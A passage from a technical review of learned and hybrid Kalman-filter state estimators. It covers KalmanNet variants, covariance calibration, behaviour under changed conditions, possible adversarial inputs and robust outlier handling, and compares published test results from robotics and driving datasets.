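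On seven drives from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car, the learned filter's drift averaged 1.10%, compared with 1.17% for an established system that uses two cameras. Plain integration of the same inertial data drifted by 1% to 549%. On three other recordings that were missing a couple of seconds of data, the learned filter's drift rose to between 2.8% and 7.4%, but the filter did not diverge.

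In a motorway bend, the network raised the covariance about a hundredfold, to 100 m²/s². Brossard and colleagues point out that the true figure must be well below this. Taken literally, that variance would mean the car typically slides sideways at 10 m/s. The network had learned a value that makes the filter ignore the rule for a few seconds, which is useful for navigation but doesn't measure how wrong the rule was. Kloss and colleagues mention a similar case in which training through the filter improved a particle filter, presumably because it learned to overestimate the motion noise.

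A larger covariance reduces the weight of a biased reading but doesn't remove the bias, so bias needs different treatment. The AI-IMU filter includes the biases of its gyroscopes and accelerometers in the state and infers them from conflicts with the two rules. A network can also predict the bias directly. In 2020 the same three researchers trained one to correct gyroscope readings, using the error in the integrated orientation as the loss.

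A bias network's mistakes are harder to contain than a covariance network's, because a wrong correction introduces a new bias that the filter's covariance doesn't account for. A bias network also depends on the bias leaving a trace in the network's input, such as a vibration pattern that accompanied a certain offset in the training data. The constant offset in the random-walk example leaves no such trace.

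### A network that outputs the gain

KalmanNet (Revach et al.) has a network compute the Kalman gain $K_t$. It therefore doesn't need the noise covariances $Q$ and $R$, which the Kalman filter uses only to compute that gain. The designer still supplies a motion model and a sensor model, which may be approximate. The filter predicts and corrects as usual, but multiplies the innovation by the network's gain.

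The network can receive up to four differences as inputs: the change in the reading since the last step, the innovation, the most recent change in the estimate, and the most recent correction. Taking differences removes most of the predictable motion and leaves quantities that depend mainly on the noise. Revach and colleagues found that the best combination of inputs varied by problem.

An ordinary filter computes its gain from $\Sigma$, which it carries from one step to the next. The network needs an equivalent memory, so it uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), which keep a vector of hidden values and update it at every step. The simpler of two versions has a single GRU layer with about ten times as many hidden values as $\Sigma$ and $S$ have entries. The second version chains three smaller GRUs in the order of the textbook calculation, one each for $Q$, $\Sigma_{t|t-1}$ and $S_t$. In one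 experiment, the second version used about 25,000 parameters instead of 500,000. The hidden values in its GRUs need not equal the corresponding covariances.

The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true state, so the training data must contain true states but no "true gains". Write $\Delta x_t$ for the correction that would have been perfect, the true state minus the prediction. The gradient is then

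$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial K_t} = 2\,(K_t\,\Delta y_t - \Delta x_t)\,\Delta y_t^\top$$

Training lowers the gain where a correction overshot and raises it where one fell short. Backpropagating through thousands of time steps is slow and unstable, so Revach and colleagues usually trained the network on short pieces of each trajectory first, then tuned it on whole trajectories.

KalmanNet's inputs include the innovation, so its gain can depend on it. In the random-walk example, the standard filter applies a gain of 0.5 to every innovation, but KalmanNet could learn to apply a gain near zero to an innovation of 20. Whether it does depends on the training recordings. If innovations of that size came from faulty readings, the best gain is small. If they came from sudden real movements, the best gain is close to 1. If none occurred, training does not determine how KalmanNet responds to them.

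KalmanNet produces no covariance. A later method reconstructs one from the learned gain, but only if there are at least as many independent readings as state variables. A robot that measures its position and has to infer its velocity does not meet that condition.

### Why squared error leaves the covariance free

A filter that keeps its covariance equations can still report the wrong variance. If a network sets $Q = 1$ and $R = 2$ in the random-walk example, the gain is 0.5 and the reported variance is 1. Dividing both $Q$ and $R$ by 100 reduces the prediction variance to 0.02 and the innovation variance to 0.04, so the gain is still 0.5. The estimates and their squared error are unchanged, but the filter now reports a variance of 0.01.

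This works for any Kalman filter. Multiplying $Q$, $R$ and the initial covariance by the same positive number $c$ multiplies $\Sigma$ and $S$ by $c$ at every step, and the factor cancels in the gain:

$$(c\,\Sigma)\,H^\top (c\,S)^{-1} = \Sigma H^\top S^{-1}$$

A network trained on squared error can learn the ratio of sensor noise to motion noise, but not the absolute size of either.

Training on the negative log-likelihood ties the reported variance to the actual error. For a single state variable with error $e$ and reported variance $P$, the loss is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log P + e^2/P)$, up to a constant. If the true mean squared error is 1, the loss is 0.5 at $P = 1$, 47.7 at $P = 0.01$, and 2.3 at $P = 100$. The loss is lowest when $P$ equals the true mean squared error, and understating the variance raises it much more than overstating it by the same factor.

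Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, combine a term of this kind with a learned gain. They begin with the unscented Kalman filter, a variant for non-linear systems that passes a few carefully placed points through the motion and sensor models and computes the mean and covariance from where the points land. Two recurrent networks adjust it. NoiseNet outputs $Q_t$ and $R_t$, with the scale of each variance limited to between a tenth and fifty times a baseline, and GainNet adds a bounded correction $\Delta K_t$ to the computed gain. Before training, both networks have no effect, so learning starts from the ordinary filter. The covariance remains explicit:

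$$\Sigma_{t|t} = \Sigma_{t|t}^{\text{UKF}} + \Delta K_t\, S_t\, \Delta K_t^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_{t|t}^{\text{UKF}}$ is the covariance the filter would compute with its own gain. The added term can only widen it, because under the filter's model any other gain gives a larger error covariance. The formula is approximate because it treats the gain as fixed, although GainNet computes the gain partly from the innovation.

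The training loss is the squared error, a small penalty on $\Delta K_t$ and two further terms. The calibration term compares the reported variance $P$ of each state variable with the actual squared error $e^2$, and averages the following quantity over all variables and time steps:

$$\ell_{\text{cal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log P + \tfrac{c}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{c\,P}\right)$$

This term is nearly the same as the log-likelihood for small errors but grows much more slowly for large ones, so a few terrible estimates cannot dominate the training. The constant $c$ sets where the slower growth begins. Because of this softening, the formula has its minimum at a variance somewhat below the true mean squared error, so the term allows slight overconfidence.

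The innovation-consistency term does the same for the innovations. It uses the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which expresses the size of an innovation relative to what the filter expected:

$$\text{NIS}_t = \Delta y_t^\top S_t^{-1} \Delta y_t, \qquad L_{\text{meas}} = \frac{1}{2}\,E\left[\log\det S_t + (\nu + n_y)\log\left(1 + \frac{\text{NIS}_t}{\nu}\right)\right]$$

If $S_t$ is right, the NIS averages $n_y$, the number of readings per step. The constant $\nu$ sets how strongly outliers affect the loss. During training, the software increases the weight of either term when its average is too far from the correct value. Unlike the calibration term, the NIS doesn't require the true state, so an operator can keep computing it after deployment.

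### What calibration achieved in tests

Ko and Shafieezadeh tested Unscented KalmanNet on recordings of eleven indoor drone flights, each time training on ten and testing on the remaining one. A filter's 95% confidence region should contain the true state 95% of the time. Unscented KalmanNet's region contained it 91.2% of the time, compared with 53.9% for Bayesian KalmanNet, a variant that estimates its uncertainty by sampling different network weights, and 2.8% for the ordinary unscented filter. Unscented KalmanNet also reduced the position error from the ordinary filter's 0.55 m to 0.43 m.

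The ordinary filter's very poor result is partly due to the test. Its velocity "readings" came from integrating the same IMU data it used for its predictions, so the two had related errors, but the filter assumed their errors were independent. Its covariances also stayed fixed at nominal values. A carefully tuned filter with an independent sensor would have been a stronger baseline.

In a simulated radar test, one reading in ten had a large extra error, as happens when a radar return jumps between parts of a target. The table gives the typical position error in metres.

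| Method | At clean readings | At corrupted readings |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reading alone, no filter | 51.8 | 354.7 |
| KalmanNet | 52.8 | 355.0 |
| Ordinary unscented filter | 89.5 | 114.6 |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74.2 | 92.9 |

KalmanNet followed the radar readings almost exactly, including the corrupted ones, even though the simulated training data contained the same kind of errors. This was little different from using no filter, which suggests that its training went badly here. The designers of a competing method ran the comparison, and someone else might have got better results from KalmanNet. Still, training on data with outliers evidently doesn't guarantee that a learned gain will discount them.

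NoiseNet can suppress an alarm based on the NIS, because it receives the innovation before it sets $R_t$. In the random-walk example, an innovation of 20 gives an NIS of 400/4 = 100, far above 6.6, which normal noise exceeds once in a hundred readings. If a network responded by raising $R$ from 2 to its limit of 100, $S$ would become 102 and the NIS would drop to 3.9. The gain would fall to 0.02, so the estimate would move by 0.4 instead of 10. This smaller correction is the right response to an outlier, but the alarm would not go off. To keep the alarm useful, a designer could also test the innovation against the fixed baseline covariance.

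### Learned dynamics

The motion model can also be a network. Kloss and colleagues use one that takes the state and the control command and outputs the change in the state. They train it through the filter with the same losses as before. Because the network outputs a change, before training it predicts that the state stays roughly the same, which is a sensible first guess.

*Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends KalmanNet to systems that have no motion model. Its Blind-KalmanNet uses one recurrent network to compute the gain and another to output a new transition matrix $F_t$ at every step. Training uses only the squared error of the final estimate. The method still needs a known sensor model, noise that averages to zero and is independent over time, and recorded trajectories with true states.

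The network that outputs $F_t$ receives the two most recent estimates and the two most recent readings, including the current one, $y_t$. The filter then compares $y_t$ with a prediction that $y_t$ has already influenced, so a false reading can pull the prediction towards itself and shrink the innovation. The design limits this by scaling each input to unit length, which keeps its direction but discards its size. The loss does not discourage this influence, because a prediction that already includes part of the correction scores just as well. Oh and colleagues deliberately train the predictor for its role in the final estimate, not for accurate one-step predictions. That probably helps accuracy, but it makes the innovation weaker evidence about whether a reading is false.

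In the main design by Oh and colleagues, a separate network first learns to map the state into a higher-dimensional space, where a single fixed matrix approximates the motion. This network learns to predict the next true state, and its weights then stay fixed while the other networks learn corrections on top. They report that this version was the most accurate in all their tests, which included recordings from a real drone.

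### Networks that carry the whole belief

In the most fully learned estimators, a recurrent network receives each reading, updates its hidden values and outputs the state estimate directly. The loss is again squared error. The network never predicts a reading, so it has no innovation or gain, and it produces a covariance only if the designer adds an output for one. Oh and colleagues, who used such a network as a baseline, note that it has to learn both prediction and correction from the data, which takes more examples and makes it more sensitive to changes in the noise or the dynamics.

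Some agents go further and learn a world model, a simulator of their surroundings in which they try out actions before taking them. Many use the recurrent state-space model, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) and later built into the Dreamer family of agents. It keeps the division into prediction and correction, but the state consists of variables that the training invents:

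$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \text{prior: } p(s_t \mid h_t), \qquad \text{posterior: } q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden memory of a recurrent network that takes the previous action $a_{t-1}$ as an input. The random variable $s_t$ represents what the memory doesn't determine, such as what is behind a door. The prior is a probability distribution for $s_t$ computed from the dynamics alone, like a Kalman filter's prediction. The posterior also uses the current observation $o_t$, typically a camera image. When the agent simulates the future, it has no observations, so it samples $s_t$ from the prior at each step.

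Training minimises, at each step, the sum

$$-\log p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t) \;-\; \log p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

The first two terms make the state informative enough to reconstruct the image and the reward $r_t$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Minimising it improves the predictions and discourages the posterior from encoding unpredictable details. The data consist of observations, actions and rewards, so no instrument has to supply true states. The method assumes that the agent will meet surroundings similar to those in the data, with sensors that behave similarly.

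The KL term is the closest thing to an innovation here. For the random-walk filter, the divergence between the corrected belief and the predicted one is $0.10 + \Delta y_t^2/16$. An ordinary innovation of 2 gives 0.35 and an innovation of 20 gives 25, so a monitor could raise an alarm when the term is large.

The comparison with a Kalman filter is limited. A Kalman filter computes the posterior from the prior using a formula with a known gain. In the recurrent state-space model, a network outputs the posterior directly from the memory and the image, and for an image unlike any in the training data, its output could be anything, including something close to the prior. The variances also describe learned variables with no physical units, so nobody can compare them with an error in metres. A monitor could instead decode the prior into a predicted image and subtract it from the real one. This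 gives an innovation in pixels, but the original design assumes the same fixed error for every pixel, so it provides no realistic estimate of how large the difference should be.

### Which outputs a monitor can still check

A residual test needs an innovation, ideally computed from a prediction made without the current reading, and a covariance that gives the innovation's expected size.

| Learned component | Innovation | Covariance |
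|---|---|---|
| Measurement from raw data, inside a Kalman filter | Yes, for the network's output and not the raw data; weaker if the prediction uses the same sensor | Yes; its scale has meaning only if the loss included it |
| Noise covariance trained on position error (AI-IMU) | Yes, against the two rules about the car's motion | Yes, but its scale is not tied to real errors |
| Bias correction | Yes, after the correction | Yes, but it omits the network's own mistakes |
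| Gain (KalmanNet) | Yes | None |
| Noise and gain with calibration terms (Unscented KalmanNet) | Yes | Yes, close to calibrated in tests; the network can widen it when an innovation is large |
| Dynamics and gain (Blind-KalmanNet) | Yes, but the prediction has already used the current reading | None |
| Recurrent network from readings to state | None | None, unless the designer adds an output |
| Recurrent state-space model | Indirect: the divergence between prior and posterior, or a difference in pixels | Only for invented variables |

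## How do learned estimators behave outside the conditions they were trained on?

A learned component is fitted to the sensors, motions and surroundings in its training data, and any of these can change after deployment. A sensor may age, a robot may start to walk differently, or a car may drive into rain. An attacker can also deliberately search for the input that does the most damage. Most measurements so far concern natural changes rather than attacks, and their results depend heavily on what information the competing filters were given.

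Many of the studies report mean squared error in decibels (dB), which is ten times its base-10 logarithm. Lower is better, and a negative value means a mean squared error below 1. A 10 dB difference is a factor of ten in the squared error, or about three in the typical error.

### A wrong model with the right training data

In their original tests of KalmanNet, published in 2021, Revach and colleagues examined the effect of mistakes in the model that the designer supplies. One test used the Lorenz attractor, a simulated, chaotic three-variable system in which small errors grow quickly. The team rotated the simulated sensors by 1°. With precise sensors (a typical error of 0.03), an extended Kalman filter given the true orientation had a typical error of 0.0095. Without the true orientation, the same filter had a typical error of 0.12, and KalmanNet had one of 0.020. When the sensors were about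 thirty times noisier, the rotation hardly mattered, and the extended filter without the true orientation did slightly better than KalmanNet.

KalmanNet had an advantage in this test because it trained on recordings from the rotated sensors, together with the true states, and so could learn a gain that partly made up for the rotation. The extended filter could use data only to tune its covariances. The test shows that good training data can substitute for some knowledge of the model. It is weak evidence about conditions that change after training, because the training and test data came from the same system.

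In another test, the team did change the conditions, training several networks on runs of 20 steps and testing them on runs of 200. KalmanNet stayed within 0.01 dB of the optimal Kalman filter. A recurrent network that mapped readings straight to the state had a typical error of 0.09 on short runs and about 800 on long ones. A similar network that also used the known motion model avoided most of this increase when it was given differences instead of raw values. The choice of inputs evidently mattered a great deal, perhaps as much as the filter structure around the network.

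The extended Kalman filter beat KalmanNet in some of Revach and colleagues' comparisons. When every filter had the correct model of the Lorenz system and the sensors measured the state directly, the extended filter won at all five noise levels, by 0.6 to 1.0 dB. It also had the noise covariances, which KalmanNet lacked, but it still lost track of the state until the team tuned its motion noise setting. When the sensors reported the position in spherical coordinates instead, KalmanNet won by 11 to 16 dB, although the extended filter still had the exact model. The extended filter's local linear approximations were presumably too crude.

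### A jump in sensor noise

Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, tested their filter under conditions that differed from its training. The filter adds a second recurrent network to KalmanNet to report a covariance. In the test, an object moves along a line at nearly constant velocity while a sensor measures its position. Halfway through each run of 150 steps, the standard deviation of the sensor noise jumps from 0.35 to 1.75.

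The team trained three copies of the filter. Copy A was trained throughout on this same jump at the same moment. Copy B was trained only on runs with constant noise of either 0.6 or 1.5, and copy C only on runs with constant noise of about 0.19 or 1.91. For comparison, one ordinary Kalman filter was given the true noise at every step, and another used a fixed standard deviation of 1.

| Filter | Error before the jump (dB) | Error just after (dB) | Normalised error before | Normalised error just after |
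|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, true noise known | −14 | −9.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Kalman filter, fixed wrong setting | −12 | −4.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Copy A, trained on the jump | −14 | −8.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Copy B, constant noise, two similar levels | −14 | −4.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Copy C, constant noise, two distant levels | −14 | −4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The normalised error measures each squared error relative to the covariance the filter reports. It should average 2 because there are two state variables, and a higher average means the filter is overconfident. With 1,000 test runs, chance alone should move this average by only about 0.1.

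Before the jump, all three copies were as accurate as the optimal filter. Five steps after it, the two copies trained without jumps did slightly worse than the Kalman filter with the wrong fixed setting, and their squared error was about 3.5 times the optimum. Falcon and colleagues found that the gains of all three copies then settled close to the optimal values, even after several jumps in a row. They conclude that accuracy stays close to the optimal filter's, which seems fair once the gains have settled but not for the first steps after a change.

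The covariances adapted less well. Copies B and C had learned only covariances like those in their training data, and copy B overestimated its errors before the jump and underestimated them afterwards. Within the same filter, the gain network responded to conditions outside its training data, while the covariance network still produced values suited to the old conditions. This is a problem for software that uses the covariance to decide how much room to leave around an obstacle.

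### Filters that keep learning in use

One remedy is to keep training after deployment, but a working robot has no record of its true state to train on. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents CASA-KalmanNet, which instead uses the innovation, the difference between the predicted and actual sensor readings. It adjusts the network's weights so that the filter predicts the next readings better. A second network uses the innovation and related signals to estimate how unreliable the filter has become and sets the strength of each adjustment accordingly, so the weights barely change when the filter seems to work well.

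The team compared this with a fixed-weight KalmanNet and with ordinary Kalman filters. The information given to the ordinary filters varied from test to test. The table shows errors in dB at one noise level from each test.

| Test | What the ordinary filter knew | Ordinary filter | Fixed KalmanNet | CASA-KalmanNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a line, sensor noise jumps | When the noise changed and its new value | −22.2 | 24.1 | −13.0 |
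| Lorenz attractor, accurate model | The full model | −13.5 | 5.7 | −5.2 |
| Lorenz attractor, motion noise changes | The initial values only | 4.6 | 10.3 | −3.8 |
| Lorenz attractor, wrong model from the start | Wrong initial values, nothing about the change | 2.5 | 3.1 | −3.7 |
| Path of a real robot, sensor noise variance rises 500-fold | The initial values only | −4.2 | 9.1 | −10.4 |

An ordinary filter with correct and current information outperformed every learned filter, at every noise level and for every kind of change the team tested. This is unsurprising in the linear tests, where the Kalman filter is optimal, but the extended Kalman filter also did better on the Lorenz attractor, where it has to approximate.

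When its settings were not updated for the change, the extended filter did worse than CASA-KalmanNet at all eight noise levels in the two Lorenz tests. It still did better at all eight than the fixed KalmanNet, which was trained once and not adjusted afterward. In these tests, then, the learned gain outperformed the outdated filter only when it was adjusted online.

The linear tests also included a classical method that estimates the changed noise covariance from the readings. It was given the time when the motion noise changed, but not the size of the change. In most cases it did slightly better than the fully informed Kalman filter, but it had an unfair advantage because it used readings from later in the run to estimate earlier states, which a robot in motion can't do.

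Some of the fixed KalmanNet's results are so poor that changed conditions can hardly explain them. In the first row of the table, its mean squared position error was about 250. Zhang and colleagues list noise increases of 20% to 50% for this set-up, so the unfiltered readings should have been far more accurate, with a mean squared error of 1.5 at most. Since Revach and colleagues got near-optimal results from KalmanNet on linear problems, its training probably went wrong here, and the gap between it and CASA-KalmanNet overstates how much adaptation can improve a well-trained network.

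The data in the last row is closer to practice but only partly real. The path comes from recordings of a wheeled robot at the University of Michigan, but the team generated the position readings by adding noise to the true path. Midway through each test window, the readings' typical error on each axis rose from 0.1 m to 2.2 m. Averaged over a whole window, readings like these have a mean squared position error of about 5 m². The fixed KalmanNet's figure was about 8, which also includes velocity errors, so it seems to have followed the noisy readings closely. The ordinary Kalman filter's figure was about 0.4, although it had no more information about the change in noise.

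The ordinary filter may have produced this result because its gain stayed low when the noise rose. KalmanNet's gain changes with the innovation, and the network was trained only on innovations typical of a sensor accurate to 0.1 m.

The value of constant updating depends on the problem. On the robot's path, a KalmanNet that updated its weights at every step reached −1.1 dB, which was worse than the ordinary filter, and it made 22,200 updates compared with CASA-KalmanNet's 10,705. In the Lorenz tests, however, constant updating also beat the uninformed extended filter.

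Zhang and colleagues made detection easier by training the change detector on the same kinds of change that they later tested, though on different runs with different change times. They tested only one change per run and left repeated changes for later work. A more basic limit is that CASA-KalmanNet learns from its innovations, which shrink again once the filter has followed a constant offset. The innovations then provide no error signal for undoing the offset, and the adjustment may even make the filter follow it sooner. The published tests changed the noise and the model matrices but did not include a biased sensor.

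### Learned filters on real traffic data

Simulations let researchers control what changes, but they may leave out what makes real data hard. A 2024 evaluation of the original KalmanNet on car radar found it less accurate and less stable than a rule-based filter. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the University of the Bundeswehr Munich have since tried to close that gap in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026). They give each type of sensor its own part of the network and add another network that adjusts the filter to the object's type, direction of travel and position relative to the car. The system estimates the state of other road users rather than the car's own, but the filtering problem is much the same.

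On nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, the learned adaptive filter's average position error along one axis was 2.13 m, compared with 4.35 m for an unscented Kalman filter built for tracking vehicles. Both filters had a median error of 0.26 m, so the learned filter's lower average came from fewer or smaller large errors. Mehrfard and colleagues say they did not tune the conventional filters intensively to this data, and tuning might have reduced their large errors. On a second dataset, from Delft, the conventional filter estimated sideways velocity clearly better, with an average error of 0.34 m/s compared with 0.57 m/s for the learned filter.

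Reported covariances remained a weak point. For each position estimate, the team checked whether the normalised error fell inside an interval that should contain 90% of cases. On nuScenes, 60% of the learned adaptive filter's estimates did, compared with 37% of the unscented filter's. With a correct covariance, the normalised error would have a median of about 1.4 and a mean of 2. The learned filter's median was 0.44, but its mean was 4.5 even after the team excluded the largest 5% of values. The filter therefore usually overstated its error but greatly understated it in a minority of cases, and a single scale factor can't correct both problems.

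These results come from real sensor data, but they don't test a change of conditions, because the training and test drives came from the same datasets. The team also used the true outlines of objects to group the laser and radar points, so none of the filters had to handle the false groupings a real detector would make. It is hard to tell how much the new filter improves on the original KalmanNet, because the tables list a "KNet Base" whose best figures the text attributes to the new filter, apparently in a version without the adjusting network.

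### A learned motion estimate beside a geometric one

A robot with a camera and an IMU usually estimates its motion by geometry. The software tracks points from image to image, integrates the inertial readings, and looks for the path that best fits both. A neural network can add another estimate of the motion between images, and the combined system often beats the network alone. That comparison doesn't show that the network contributed anything, since the geometric part might have done as well without it.

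Zhang and Lu (2026) separated the two in *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual–Inertial Estimation?*. They ran VINS-Fusion, an established geometric estimator, with and without the output of a motion network called MonoViT, keeping the images, timestamps, starting conditions and all other settings the same. The table gives the typical position error in metres on four recordings from the KITTI collection of car drives.

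| Recording | VINS-Fusion alone | With the network | With the network at five times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| 6 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| 7 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 25.2 |
| 9 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 35.7 |
| Mean | 50.1 | 50.0 | 54.2 |

The network made practically no difference at the normal weight and worsened the results on every recording at the higher weight. Yet on recording 9, the network alone had an error of 42.6 m and the combined system had an error of 31.8 m. Comparing only these two figures would have made the combination look like a clear success.

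This is likely because the geometric estimator already had most of what the network could provide. A network that uses one camera also can't distinguish a small movement near the camera from a large one further away, so its estimate of scale drifts. MonoViT was accurate over short stretches, but its error on recording 9 passed 100 m near the end. Over 20 images, its typical error was 2.4 m, compared with 29 m for VINS-Fusion. That comparison looks doubtful because 20 images cover about two seconds, and a car travels roughly 29 m in that time. The measure may still contain a mismatch between coordinate frames.

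Changing how VINS-Fusion handles the camera's position and angle relative to the IMU, which involves no learning, had a much larger effect. The software can keep these values fixed or re-estimate them during the drive. When Zhang and Lu let it re-estimate them, starting from the correct values, the mean error rose from 50.1 m to 73.0 m without the network and from 50.0 m to 76.2 m with it, while errors over short stretches changed by less than 2%. The software could adjust these values to compensate for errors from other sources, and the estimated path stayed smooth while it drifted away from the true one. Letting an estimator adapt values that are already correct can therefore make it less accurate.

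The study covers one network and four recordings, and Zhang and Lu acknowledge they cannot show that the recordings were chosen before the results were known. It is good evidence that a learned addition can be worthless in a system that looks successful, but it does not establish how often this happens or whether a network that output its own uncertainty would do better.

### A gait absent from training

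Four-legged robots test learned estimators harder because they can change gait in an instant, which changes the pattern of sensor readings. Conventional estimators assume that a foot on the ground stays still, so they can use the joint angles to calculate how the body moves relative to that foot. This assumption is wrong when a foot slips, and it doesn't help when all the feet are in the air.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GAIT*, trained a network to estimate the body's velocity, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from IMU and joint readings. A Kalman filter then uses the estimate as a measurement. All the training data came from a simulated robot that either trotted, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, or stood almost still. The team then tested the network on a real Unitree Go1 robot in three other gaits: bounding (the front legs move together, then the hind legs), pacing (the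 legs on one side move together) and pronking (all four legs leave the ground at once). The table gives the typical velocity error, in metres per second, for this method, an older learned estimator and a conventional filter that relies on foot contact.

| Gait | GAIT | Older learned estimator | Conventional contact filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot (in training) | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.140 |
| Bound | 0.318 | 0.401 | 0.340 |
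| Pace | 0.318 | 0.677 | 0.425 |
| Pronk | 0.363 | 0.566 | 0.422 |

Both networks beat the conventional filter on the trot, but the older network was the least accurate of the three methods on the three new gaits. Testing only on the trot would therefore have wrongly favored it over the filter. GAIT still beat the filter on the new gaits, but its error was roughly three times as large as on the trot.

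Unfamiliarity explains only part of the increase. The conventional filter, which wasn't trained on any gait, also saw its error grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3, so state must be harder to estimate during the new gaits. A second experiment separates the two effects better. Seo and colleagues trained the networks on the other three gaits and tested them on the trot. GAIT's error was 0.120 m/s, only 14% higher than when its training had included the trot. The older network's error doubled to 0.274 m/s. Because the test motion stayed the same, these increases come from the change in training data.

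The networks differ mainly in how they receive the sensor data. The older one takes all readings as one long list. GAIT keeps the gyroscope, the accelerometer and each leg separate and uses an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each at every moment. In the trot, the weights of diagonal legs rose together. When the robot switched to a bound, the front legs became one pair and the hind legs another, although the network had not been trained on that gait. During training, the software also hid a random 20% of the inputs. A version that used attention but grouped the readings by type instead of by leg did worse than GAIT on all three new gaits, with an error of 0.534 m/s on the pace, so grouping by leg seems to matter.

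The uncertainty estimate also behaved sensibly in a pronk, rising whenever all four feet were in the air and the legs gave no direct information about the body's speed. Seo and colleagues show this pattern over time but do not report how often the true velocity fell within the predicted range. They tested one robot and started the filter from the true state in each run.

Terrain that wasn't in the simulation was less of a problem than a new gait. On loose pebbles and planks, GAIT had an error of 0.187 m/s, the older network 0.194 m/s and the conventional filter 0.235 m/s. Slipping feet affected the conventional filter most because they violate its central assumption. The better estimator therefore depends on whether a change contradicts the training data or the designer's model.

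### Inputs crafted to mislead

The changes described so far did not depend on how the estimator works, but an attacker with a copy of the network can compute which change to the input moves the output furthest, using derivatives as training does to reduce the error. An attacker who can only observe outputs has to search for an effective change by trial and error. A digital test of such an attack alters pixel values after the camera has recorded them, so it measures how sensitive the network is. A physical test places a pattern in the scene, and the pattern also has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light.

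If a network gives a Kalman filter both a position and a variance, a corrupted image can distort the filter's estimate through either output. In the random-walk example, the prediction has variance 2. Suppose a pattern in the image shifts the network's position output by 3 units while the network reports its usual variance of 2. The gain is 0.5, so the estimate moves by 1.5 units. The pattern can also increase the weight the filter gives to the shifted position by lowering the reported variance. If that variance falls to 0.02, the gain rises to 0.99 and the estimate moves by almost the full 3 units.

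A false detection can also affect the filter's estimates after it ends. For example, a drone hovers above a landing marker and tracks the marker's relative position and velocity. At each image, its filter corrects the position by 0.5 times the innovation and the velocity, in metres per image, by 0.17 times the innovation. A standard Kalman filter can converge to these gains. If the detector places the marker 1 m too far to the left for three images, the position estimate ends up 1.03 m off, and the filter also estimates that the marker is moving left at 0.22 m per image. If correct detections resume at the next image, the position error falls to about 0.3 m within two images. If the detector instead loses the marker for ten images, the filter keeps predicting the false motion, and the error grows to 3.2 m.

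Learned mapping and place recognition can spread a single error more widely. Place-recognition software compares the current image with stored ones and treats a match as a return to a known place. The mapping software then bends the whole recorded path so that the two visits coincide. Zhang and Lu found that, even without an attacker, such corrections made the path better or worse depending on the starting estimate. A false match is more dangerous because the software joins two places that are actually apart and spreads the resulting error over everything recorded between the two visits. The size of the image change needed to cause a false match depends on the recognition network and on whether the software checks matches against the geometry of the scene before accepting them.

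An attacker can use false readings to change KalmanNet's learned gain, which isn't possible in an ordinary linear filter. Because readings also affect KalmanNet's memory, one false reading might raise the weight of the next. If a filter adjusts itself online, as CASA-KalmanNet does, an attacker who controls its readings also supplies its training data.

It is not yet known whether either route works in practice. The KalmanNet tests described above used random noise, altered models or ordinary recordings, and none included an adversary who chose readings to distort the learned gain. They therefore don't show that KalmanNet is robust to attack, and the fixed KalmanNet performed poorly even with non-adversarial noise.

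## How do robust filters limit the damage from bad readings?

A filter can limit how far a bad reading moves the estimate without identifying why the reading is wrong. Some robust filters change the correction step so that a single surprising reading has little effect. Others keep the ordinary correction step but use a gain that still works tolerably if the noise model is wrong. The two approaches protect against different errors, and the second can even make a filter more sensitive to an outlier.

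In the random-walk example, the gain is 0.5 and innovations have a standard deviation of 2. An innovation of 20 is therefore ten standard deviations, and the ordinary filter moves its estimate by 10.

### Rejecting, clipping and down-weighting

The oldest remedy is to ignore any reading that the filter considers too improbable. The filter applies its correction only if

$$\Delta y_t^\top S_t^{-1} \Delta y_t \le \tau^2$$

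and otherwise keeps its prediction. *Robust Filtering* (2025), a thesis on outlier-robust estimation, lists rejection at three standard deviations among the basic robust versions of the Kalman filter. In the example, $\tau = 3$ sets the limit at 6, so the filter rejects the innovation of 20 and the estimate does not move. Ordinary Gaussian noise exceeds this limit about once in 370 readings.

Clipping keeps the reading but limits the size of the innovation:

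$$\hat{x}_{t|t} = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + K_t\,\psi(\Delta y_t), \qquad \psi(\Delta y) = \Delta y \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\delta\sqrt{S}}{|\Delta y|}\right)$$

The idea comes from Peter Huber's work on robust statistics in the 1960s. The ordinary filter minimises squared deviations, so large ones dominate the estimate. Huber's loss is quadratic for small deviations but only linear for large ones, which limits how much any one reading can change the estimate. With $\delta = 3$, the filter treats the innovation of 20 as 6 and moves its estimate by 3, as it would for an innovation of 2,000.

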